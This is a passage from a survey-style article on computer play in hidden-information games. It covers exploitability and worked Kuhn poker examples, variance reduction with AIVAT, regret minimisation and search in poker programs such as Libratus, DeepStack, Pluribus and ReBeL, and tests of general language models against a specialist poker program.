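# Specialist Game Programs and General Language Models in Games of Hidden Information

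## Hidden-information games and how strength in them is measured

In an imperfect-information game, at least one player cannot see part of the state, such as another player's cards. Poker is the best-known example. In Stratego, a two-player board game, each side conceals the ranks of its pieces. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven, players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once. Chess and Go are perfect-information games because both players see the whole board.

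Two kinds of computer player compete at these games. A specialist is a program that has been trained, or equipped with search, for one game or one family of games. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations each time the program must make a decision. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, describes one current specialist, a commercial poker program called GTO Wizard AI. It learned through self-play, playing hundreds of millions of hands against copies of itself, and it recomputes its strategy as each hand unfolds. A general language-model agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that was not trained for the game. It reads the state of the game as text and answers with a move. In the paper's tests, each model received its cards, the chip counts and the betting so far, and returned an action with a sentence or two of reasoning. It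 had no calculator or other tool. The prompts, memory, rules and tools that developers place around such a model are called its scaffold.

The Diplomacy program Cicero is a hybrid that combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), as Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani note in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026).

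### Equilibrium and exploitability

A poker player who holds two aces before any shared cards appear could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands. These possibilities form one information set, which consists of all the game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The player therefore has to act the same way in all of them. The opponent's range is the probability distribution over those hidden hands, given what has happened so far, and every bet changes it. For example, if an opponent bets strong hands often and weak hands rarely, a bet shifts the range towards strong hands.

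Good players need to avoid revealing their cards through their play, so they use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, equilibrium strategies have guarantees that they lack in other games. Such a game has a value, which is the average result that the first player can secure whatever the second does, and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets, on average, at least the value of their seat, even against an opponent who knows the full strategy. If two people compute equilibrium strategies separately,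 those strategies still form an equilibrium when played against each other.

These guarantees make an absolute measure of strength possible. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ in seat *i* as

ε(σ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(σ, b(σ)),

where vᵢ is the value of the seat and uᵢ(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns against its best response. Poker players alternate seats, so the value over a pair of hands is zero. An agent's exploitability is then simply what a best responder wins from it per hand, averaged over both seats.

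### Kuhn poker, worked out

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduces poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, here called Jack, Queen and King, from lowest to highest. Each player antes one chip and draws a card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player passes or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the ante. After a pass, the second player either passes too, which ends the hand, or bets, and then the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of the three cards and the two situations in which that player may have to act.

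Some choices are easy. Nobody should fold a King or call with a Jack. Opening with a bet on the Queen is pointless too, as Miao explains in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker* (2014), because a Jack will fold to it and a King will call. Kuhn showed that the remaining decisions have these equilibrium probabilities:

| Decision | Probability |
|---|---|
| First player bets a King | γ, any number from 0 to 1 |
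| First player bets a Jack (a bluff) | γ/3 |
| First player passes with a Queen, then calls a bet | γ/3 + 1/3 |
| Second player bets a Jack after a pass (a bluff) | 1/3 |
| Second player calls a bet with a Queen | 1/3 |

The second player always bets or calls with a King, and passes with a Queen if the first player passes. When both play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

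The thirds come from making the opponent indifferent between two choices. Suppose the first player has passed with a Queen and now faces a bet. The second player bets every King and some fraction x of Jacks. Calling wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King, while folding always loses one. Calling and folding break even when 2x − 2 = −(1 + x), which gives x = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player should always fold the Queen, and if more often, always call. The right amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that when the bet is twice the ante, bluffing disappears and the value of the game becomes zero.

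Suppose the first player bets every King, never bluffs with a Jack, and calls with the Queen two-thirds of the time. That calling rate is correct for γ = 1, so the missing bluff is the only fault. The table gives the first player's average result in each of the six equally likely deals. The best responder differs from the equilibrium player only in folding every Queen to a bet, because it knows that the first player bets only with a King.

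| First player's card | Second player's card | Against equilibrium play | Against a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 | +1 |
| **Average** | | **−1/18** | **−1/9** |

Only the result of the last deal changes. The first player, who never bluffs, no longer wins an extra chip one time in three when holding the King against the Queen, so their average loss doubles.

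Never bluffing with a Jack costs more in the second seat than in the first. Against a second player with this habit, a best responder in the first seat folds the Queen to every bet, bets every King, and wins 1/18 of a chip per hand from a seat that loses 1/18 when both players play optimally. Averaged over both seats, the best responder wins (1/9 + 1/18)/2 = 1/12 of a chip per hand, which is the never-bluffer's exploitability.

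An equilibrium opponent, by contrast, wins nothing on average from a player who never bluffs when the two play each seat equally often. Provost and colleagues class this error as a frequency mistake, in which the player picks an action that belongs to equilibrium play but uses it in the wrong proportion. Folding a King would be an expected-value mistake, which loses chips even to an equilibrium player. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a match against it detects only expected-value mistakes. A language model that broke even with it could still be highly exploitable.

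### Games with shared scores or many players

In Hanabi all the players share one score, so there is no adversary whose best response could define a useful worst case. Equilibrium is also a weak standard, because a poor convention for giving hints can be an equilibrium. If every player follows it, nobody can improve the score by abandoning it alone. Good conventions can also be incompatible. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers and score only if they pull the same one. A program that always pulls the left lever scores perfectly in self-play, and so does one that always pulls the right, but the two score nothing when paired with each other. Hanabi researchers therefore also use cross-play, in which a program plays with partners it did not train with. A program that scores well with its own copies and badly with other partners has learned something closer to a private code than to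 general skill at the game.

In games with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player using it. In one family of equilibria for three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other by changing a single probability. This doesn't reduce the second player's own winnings or break the equilibrium, and the opponent who loses out has made no error. If players choose strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. In Diplomacy, where alliances decide most games, results depend heavily on the other players, so the usual measure of strength is an average score over many games against a stated pool of opponents, preferably including people.

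Even an average can mislead when the players' roles differ. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran about 31,000 games of Werewolf on *Game Arena*, a Kaggle platform where language models play one another. In these games, eight players hold secret roles on two opposing teams. A model's raw win rate depends on both its skill and the roles it happened to draw, so the researchers estimated each model's contribution separately for every role.

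### Worst-case strength and match results

The standard test for poker programs is heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em in which players choose how much to bet. Each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. Testers report big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100) or thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/hand). One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, or 50 mbb/hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/hand.

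Exploitability is much harder to compute in Texas hold'em than in Kuhn poker. Even the simpler limit version, with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, and visiting them all at three billion a second would take about ten years. Johanson and colleagues found shortcuts that cut the calculation to just over a day on 72 processors, and applied them to limit programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs differed widely in exploitability, but their match results reflected almost none of this. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program tested, was exploitable for 300 mbb/hand. Hyperborean, which lost to Rockhopper by only 3 mbb/hand, was exploitable for 135, and PULPO, which lost to Rockhopper by 9, was exploitable for 399.

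The competition's version of no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) gives a lower bound instead. Its method, "local best response", uses the tested program's strategy to track its range of possible hands exactly, then picks the most profitable bet on the assumption that both sides will only check or call afterwards. Because the method plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/hand of one another. The two of them that Lisý and Bowling could test, and two older competition programs, each lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand to local best response, at least four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

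Low losses to local best response do not prove that a program is sound, however. Against one program that used all the card information, a restricted version of the method lost 536 mbb/hand, although a full best response using the same bets would have won 90. High exploitability is also limited as evidence of weakness, because an opponent must know the whole strategy in advance to win the full amount. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without that knowledge could win the 135 mbb/hand available against even their least exploitable program. The action probabilities of a language model behind a commercial interface cannot be read off easily, so match results are usually the only evidence of its strength.

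### Luck and the number of hands

Match results in poker are very noisy. In a simulation of one million hands with stacks of 100 big blinds, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand, against a professional's edge of 0.05. The standard error of an average over *n* hands is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one hand. For a margin m to lie outside a 95% interval around zero, a match needs roughly

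n = (1.96 × s / m)² hands.

One way to reduce the effect of luck is the duplicate deal, in which the players play every deal twice, with seats and cards swapped, so that neither side keeps the better hands. In the poker part of *Game Arena*, each pair of models played 10,000 deals in both directions. Duplicate deals remove only some of the luck, because the betting diverges as soon as the players act differently. Lisý and Bowling combined duplicate deals with an average over the hands the opponent could have held, and their confidence intervals shrank by about 20%.

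AIVAT, introduced by Burch and colleagues, does far better. It is based on the control variate, a standard statistical device that Kim and Sandholm (2026) describe in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The device corrects a noisy result v using a second quantity w that is correlated with v and has a known average ω. The corrected result, v − c(w − ω), has the same average as v for any constant c. With the best choice of c, its variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of v, where ρ is the correlation between v and w. Cutting the standard deviation to a third requires a correlation of about 0.94.

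In poker, the second quantity is an estimate of luck. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT averages the position's estimated value over all the cards that could have come, then subtracts the estimated value after the card that did come. The difference averages to zero over many hands because the odds of each card are public. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the tester knows, and replaces that player's actual hand with an average over every hand they could have held, weighted by likelihood. Poor value estimates make the method less effective but do not bias it. In the simulation, the standard deviation fell from 13 big blinds to about 4.

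These two figures give the following match lengths:

| Margin | Hands needed, counting chips | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bb/100 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 9 bb/100 | 80,000 | 7,800 |
| 5 bb/100 | 260,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 bb/100 | 6.5 million | 630,000 |

These match lengths are minimums. If a player's true edge equals the margin, a match of the listed length would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting the edge four times in five takes about twice as many hands. In a real match close to the 9 bb/100 row, the program Claudico lost to four professionals in 2015 by slightly more than that margin over 80,000 hands. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

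AIVAT suits matches between a specialist and a language model well because it needs only one side's strategy, and the specialist can supply the probabilities of its own actions. In the March 2026 test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 5,000 hands ahead by 29 and 21 bb/100 in chips, but their AIVAT scores were −18 and −20. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, a chip count over 5,000 hands has a standard error of about 18 bb/100, so these leads are weak evidence of skill. When two language models play each other, neither side's probabilities are known, and a tester can correct only for the luck of the cards. In the simulation by Burch and colleagues, that correction cut the standard deviation by only 18%.

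The method can be abused if testers don't fix the value estimates before they see the data. Kim and Sandholm fitted the estimates to hands already played in a match between the six-player poker program Pluribus and human professionals. In their result, all fourteen participants won more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

### Weak opponents

Even a precise score measures only how a player did against a particular opponent. Kelidari and colleagues trained small programs for Gin Rummy, a two-player card game of drawing and discarding. Their programs beat a random player more than 99% of the time and tied with copies of themselves, but a fixed rule-based expert that they had never faced in training beat every one of them, in 70 to 99% of games. The expert was not optimal either. It ignored the opponent's hidden cards, and a search program that could see them beat it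 85% of the time.

A program can also win large amounts from weak players because it is good at exploiting their errors, which is a different skill from playing close to equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program trained to adapt to its opponent's past hands in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. The program won about 1.0 big blind per hand from a set of deliberately flawed players, twice as much as a comparable program trained only against versions of itself.

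A further problem with contests among language models is that some must finish ahead however badly they all play, because one model's winnings are another's losses. In the *Game Arena* poker tournament of early 2026, Grok 4 won 27 bb/100 against nine other language models, yet it lost 60 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in the test by Provost and colleagues. The conditions differed, since *Game Arena* used stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200 and showed the models earlier hands with both players' cards exposed. But weak opposition explains part of Grok 4's success. GPT-5 mini lost 95 bb/100, which added about 10.5 bb/100 on average to the scores of the other nine, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings.

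## 2007–2020: Poker programs become superhuman through regret minimisation and search

Almost every strong poker program of these years learned its strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published in 2007. CFR plays a game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done better in the games so far. In limit hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, this was enough to come very close to perfect play. No-limit hold'em is a far larger game, and programs began to beat professionals at it only in late 2016, after researchers found ways to combine CFR with search during the hand.

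### Regret matching

CFR rests on a simple rule for a single repeated decision. After T rounds, a player's regret for an action a is what the player would have won by choosing a every time, minus what the player's actual strategies won:

Rᵀ(a) = Σₜ [u(a, τₜ) − u(σₜ, τₜ)],

where σₜ and τₜ are the player's and the opponent's strategies in round t, and u is the player's average winnings. Regret matching then sets the next strategy in proportion to the positive regrets:

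σₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rᵗ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rᵗ(b), 0).

Actions with negative regret get probability zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows the rule at work. It comes from Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. The winner takes two points instead of one if either player chose scissors, and in equilibrium both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. (Ordinary rock-paper-scissors would make a dull example, because a learner that starts at random is already at equilibrium.)

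Two copies of the learner begin by choosing uniformly at random. Against a uniform opponent, rock earns 1/3 of a point on average, because it loses one point to paper and wins two from scissors. Paper earns −1/3 and scissors earns zero. The uniform strategy earns zero, so these three numbers are the regrets. Only rock's regret is positive, so both copies play rock in the second round. Against rock, paper would have earned one point and scissors would have lost two, which brings the total regrets for rock, paper and scissors to 1/3, 2/3 and −2. In the third round, both copies play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3.

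| Round | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Earnings of each action against it | Total regret afterwards | Average strategy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −4/3, 1, 2/3 | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 |

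The current strategy swings from rock to paper and then towards scissors, but the average strategy approaches equilibrium. In this game, the average strategy's exploitability equals the largest total regret divided by the number of rounds. It is 1/3 after each of the first three rounds, falls to 1/4 after the fourth, and rises to 0.37 after the fifth. Regret matching still keeps it below a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds, so it approaches zero as T grows.

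### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

Suppose that after many rounds neither player has an average regret above ε for any action, and that the first player has won an average of w per round. A fixed action earns the same on average against the opponent's past strategies as against the opponent's average strategy. No action can therefore earn the first player more than w + ε against the second player's average strategy. In a zero-sum game the second player has won −w per round, so by the same reasoning no action can earn the second player more than −w + ε against the first player's average strategy. The two best responses together win at most 2ε, so the exploitability, averaged over both seats, is at most ε.

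The proof depends on w and −w cancelling. In games with more than two players, or in which both sides can gain, the corresponding terms need not cancel, so low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to equilibrium.

### From one decision to a whole hand

A poker player makes several decisions in a hand, and CFR runs regret matching separately at each information set. For this it needs a measure of how good an action is at that one point. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

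v(I, a) = Σ_h π(h) × u(h, a),

where h runs over the game states in I. The weight π(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to h if the player did everything possible to get there. The last term, u(h, a), is the player's average result after taking a in h, with both sides following their current strategies from then on. The player's own earlier probabilities stay out of the weight, so a decision that the current strategy seldom reaches still receives a full-sized update.

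In Kuhn poker, for example, both players act at random in the first iteration. Suppose the first player has passed with a Queen and faces a bet from an opponent who holds a Jack or a King. Each of these deals has probability 1/6 and the opponent bets half the time, so each state has weight 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for a counterfactual value of zero. Folding loses one chip in both cases, for −1/6. The current strategy of calling half the time is worth −1/12, so the regret for calling rises by 1/12 and the regret for folding falls by 1/12. In the next iteration the first player always calls here. If the opponent later bluffs too rarely, calling will start to lose and its regret will fall.

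A player's regret over the whole game is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at all the information sets. CFR can therefore reduce regret at each information set separately, and the argument about averages also applies to the full game. When averaging, CFR weights each iteration's choice at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching it.

A complete pass through a large game is slow. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a faster version, Monte Carlo CFR, in which one player tries every action while the program draws the opponent's actions at random from the current strategy. Their program, Libratus, also skipped most actions with very negative regret, which made learning about three times faster.

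The method's first major success was Cepheus, a 2015 program for heads-up limit hold'em. Bowling, Burch and two colleagues used CFR+, a faster variant, to compute its strategy for the entire game in advance. The game has about 10¹³ distinct decision points when hands that differ only in their suits are counted as one, which loses nothing. The evidence for Cepheus's strength is how close its strategy is to equilibrium, rather than a match against people. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes limit hold'em as "essentially solved" since Cepheus.

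### Abstraction and its price

No-limit hold'em is too large for CFR to visit every decision point even once. For almost twenty years, developers usually handled this with abstraction. They replaced the game with a smaller one of around 10¹⁴ situations, solved the smaller game, and translated real situations into it during play.

Bet abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes. A program that has learned responses to bets of $100 and $200 treats a bet of $101 as $100. Card abstraction puts similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, in one bucket, and the program plays them all the same way. The strategy that Libratus computed before its matches grouped 55 million possible hands on the third betting round into 2.5 million buckets, and 2.4 billion on the fourth into 1.25 million.

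Both kinds of abstraction lose information, and opponents can exploit the loss. A bet of $150 falls between the sizes the program has prepared for, and the right response may differ from both stored ones. Moravčík and colleagues measured the weakness caused by limiting bet sizes separately from that caused by buckets. They built a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot, or bet everything. Even with stacks of only 100 big blinds, it took about 14 CPU-years to compute and filled almost two terabytes of memory. Local best response, Lisý and Bowling's exploiting method, lost 536 mbb/hand to this program when limited to the same bets. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes on the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/hand.

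Brown and Sandholm found the same weakness in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the abstraction. A program that rounded the missing bet to a nearby size was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, compared with 119 mbb/hand for a program that computed a new response whenever the bet occurred.

### Why looking ahead is harder with hidden cards

Chess programs routinely compute their moves during play. They look some moves ahead, estimate the value of each position they reach, and work backwards to the best move. This works because a chess position has the same value however the players arrived at it.

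The variant of rock-paper-scissors shows how search can fail when information is hidden. The first player chooses in secret, and the second player then responds. A search that looks one move ahead needs a value for each of the three positions after the first player's choice. At equilibrium, the second player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rock then loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, so its average is zero, as it is for paper and scissors. Even with these exact values, the search has no basis for choosing the correct mixture over playing rock every time. Yet an opponent who learned that the first player always plays rock would answer with paper and win every round.

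The three zeros are accurate only while the first player mixes correctly. What the search needs is the value of a whole set of probabilities. If the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and the second player makes the best reply, the first player earns

V(r, p, s) = −max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r).

The terms in brackets are the second player's earnings from rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock gives V = −1, the uniform strategy gives −1/3, and the equilibrium mixture gives zero, which is the maximum. A program can therefore find the equilibrium by searching over probabilities, but not by searching over moves.

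The triple (r, p, s) is a simple public belief state. In general, a public belief state consists of everything all players can see and the probabilities of each player's possible private information, given both strategies. In poker, it is the public cards, the pot and both players' ranges.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which two players each hold one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, 156 numbers in all, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Both players then update the 104 probabilities that describe the two hidden cards, 52 for each. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so this is a perfect-information game, but the best strategies are the same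 as in the original.

The conversion makes search possible in principle, but the states are enormous. A hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a state for two players needs 2,652 probabilities, and a move specifies what to do with every pair. Programs cannot try such moves one by one as a chess program does, so they run CFR inside the part of the game they are searching. They re-evaluate the positions at the edge of that part on every iteration, because the ranges there change whenever the strategies do.

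### Re-solving part of a hand safely

A program in the middle of a hand cannot know the true belief state, because a real opponent does not announce their strategy. In what researchers call unsafe search, the program assumes that the opponent has played the equilibrium strategy it computed for them, and works out their range from that. Suppose CFR has estimated the first player's strategy in the variant game as 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. Paper is a best reply to those numbers, so the search may select paper for the second player every time. An opponent who expects this can play scissors and win two points a round.

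Safe methods add the constraint that the new strategy must not make the opponent better off with any hand they might hold. To enforce this, the program solves an altered version of the remaining game in which the opponent receives a random hand and can either play on or take a fixed payment equal to what that hand was worth under the old strategy. If a hand is worth more than its payment against the new strategy, the opponent will play on with it, and CFR will correct the strategy in response. Libratus used estimates of these payments. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game.

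They also tested the methods on three versions of hold'em small enough for exact calculation. The table gives exploitability in mbb/hand when the program re-solved the game once, at the start of the final betting round.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

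Safe re-solving cut exploitability by a factor of at least four in every game. Unsafe re-solving cut it further in the small game, but in the large two-round game it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as it was without re-solving.

### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, re-solves the game at every decision and discards the resulting strategy after one action. Between decisions it keeps only its own range (the probability of each hand it might hold) and the value of each hand the opponent might hold. Neither needs updating when the opponent bets, so DeepStack never has to round the bet to one of a fixed set of sizes.

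Solving to the end of the hand would take too long in the early rounds, so DeepStack searches only to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. The network takes the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand either player could hold. With a few bet sizes per decision, each search covers about ten million decision points and takes under five seconds on one consumer graphics card. The team trained the main networks on eleven million random poker situations. Solving these situations took more than 175 core-years of processor time and half a year on a graphics card.

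If the network's error is below ε and CFR runs for T iterations, the method's exploitability is guaranteed to be below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which voids this guarantee, but local best response still failed to exploit it, losing at least 350 mbb/hand in every main test.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack for a total of 44,852 hands. Its winnings, corrected for luck with AIVAT, averaged 486 mbb/hand, nearly ten times a good margin for a professional. Only eleven players completed the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for. DeepStack beat them by 394 mbb/hand, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm objected that the players were not specialists in the two-player game. Another weakness was that only the top three finishers won money,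 so a player who had fallen behind had little financial reason to concentrate.

Libratus faced stronger opponents. It started with a "blueprint", a strategy computed in advance for a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction. It followed the blueprint closely in the first two betting rounds, where the abstraction kept every hand distinct. From the third round on, it re-solved the rest of the hand without grouping similar hands together, and did so again each time the opponent chose a bet size outside its current abstraction. At night it computed responses to three of the bet sizes that had exposed the largest gaps in the blueprint.

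In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all leading heads-up specialists, who split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won 147 mbb/hand and finished ahead of each of them. This is better evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's larger margin, because the opponents were better and had weeks to look for weaknesses. Libratus also used a great deal of computation, over 15 million core-hours in total according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026).

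### Pluribus: six players

With six players, solving to the end of the hand becomes too slow and CFR loses its guarantee of reaching equilibrium. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) still used the same methods for their six-player program, Pluribus. They aimed to beat strong humans consistently rather than approximate an equilibrium.

Pluribus searches a limited distance ahead and does not use belief-state values. Where the search stops, every player chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A one-sided plan then does badly, much as always playing rock does against someone who can switch to paper. Before acting on its actual hand, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets do not reveal its cards.

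Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) priced at about $144 of cloud computing. It needed so little computation partly because Pluribus used a version of CFR that gives later iterations more weight. After T iterations, the first, random iteration has a weight of 1/T in ordinary CFR and 2/(T(T + 1)) in this version. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, while Libratus had used 100.

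Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen who each had career winnings above $1 million. It won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. In a separate test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and together lost 33 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were significant in one-sided tests, although a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the first just includes zero.

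### ReBeL: learning through search

The earlier programs used search to play, but unlike the best Go programs, none used it during self-play to learn. ReBeL, by Brown and colleagues, uses search for both. It starts from a public belief state, runs CFR over the next part of the game, and records the values it finds as training data for its neural network. It then moves to one of the belief states at the edge of the search and repeats the process until the hand ends. Better estimates from the network improve the searches, which then produce better training data.

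The choice of training situations mattered a great deal. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random belief states, roughly DeepStack's approach without its poker-specific aids, learned nothing useful. The version trained through self-play became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR over the whole shortened game.

ReBeL also addresses unsafe search by picking one CFR iteration at random and assuming that everyone is playing that iteration's strategy. Any single iteration may be badly unbalanced, like the rounds of pure rock and pure paper in the table of regrets, but a player who picks among them at random plays the average strategy overall.

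Dong Kim, who had lost the least to Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL and lost 165 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 69. ReBeL used no card buckets and less poker knowledge than its predecessors, though people still chose its bet sizes. It needed far more hardware to train than Pluribus did. Its training data was generated on 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

The table puts the matches on one scale. The intervals for Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL are 1.96 times the reported standard errors.

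| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin in mbb/hand (95% interval) | Main computation before play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 | 175 core-years and half a GPU-year |
| Libratus | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 ± 76 | over 15 million core-hours |
| Pluribus, one copy | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 ± 49 | 12,400 core-hours |
| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 33 ± 29 | as above |
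| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 135 | 720 GPUs, for data generation |

The margins cannot be used to rank the programs, because the opponents differed and Pluribus played a different form of the game. Libratus and ReBeL both played Kim, but Libratus's winning margin against him, 29 mbb/hand with a standard error of about 78, is too imprecise to compare with ReBeL's.

### How much of the strength came from search

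Brown and Sandholm made the clearest measurement by running several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

| Version of Libratus | Result in mbb/hand (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| With search, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
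| With full search | 63 ± 28 |

Search added about 71 mbb/hand to the raw blueprint and 45 mbb/hand to the tidied one, making a program that had been roughly level with the previous champion clearly superior to it. The gain against a worst-case opponent is probably larger, since computing a fresh response to an unfamiliar bet cut exploitability more than tenfold in the small game. All these tests added search to an already strong stored strategy, so they do not establish what search would do for a language model.

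The other programs provide less evidence of how much search adds to playing strength. DeepStack has no version without search because it has no stored strategy. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm judged that testing each component separately would take too many resources. They called depth-limited search the most important improvement and estimated that it cut the computation and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000, but this estimate does not measure playing strength. Brown and colleagues did not report how ReBeL plays hold'em with search switched off.

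### Slumbot

Few researchers could test their own programs against these programs. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code of Libratus and Pluribus because people play poker for money, and Brown and colleagues withheld ReBeL's poker code partly to prevent cheating. The annual competition, which had let developers compare programs, ended in 2018. Provost and colleagues explain that its strict computing limits no longer suited programs that search during play.

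Eric Jackson's Slumbot won that last competition. It is an older kind of program that computes a complete strategy for an abstracted game in advance, then looks up its moves during play. In 2021 Jackson opened a public interface that let anyone's program play against it, and Slumbot became the standard opponent, mainly because it was strong and available. Li and colleagues call it the best open-source poker program before 2025. Among published results, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/hand and Modicum, a two-player forerunner of Pluribus, beat it by 11, each with a standard error of 5.

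Slumbot has the usual weaknesses of abstraction. Its 2016 version lost 4,020 mbb/hand to local best response. A challenger can therefore do well against it by finding bets it handles badly, without playing well in general. Its interface also lacks a strong correction for luck, so testers need very long matches. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat it by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands.

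## 2019–2025: Trained specialists for Hanabi, Diplomacy and Stratego

The poker programs relied on two-player poker being zero-sum, which makes an equilibrium strategy safe against any opponent, and on a player having only 1,326 possible hands, which lets a program track the probability of each. Hanabi has no opponents, and Diplomacy has seven players who bargain with one another. Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, but its pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. For these games, researchers turned from CFR to neural networks trained on human games or by reinforcement learning, and added search where it was computationally feasible.

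### Hanabi

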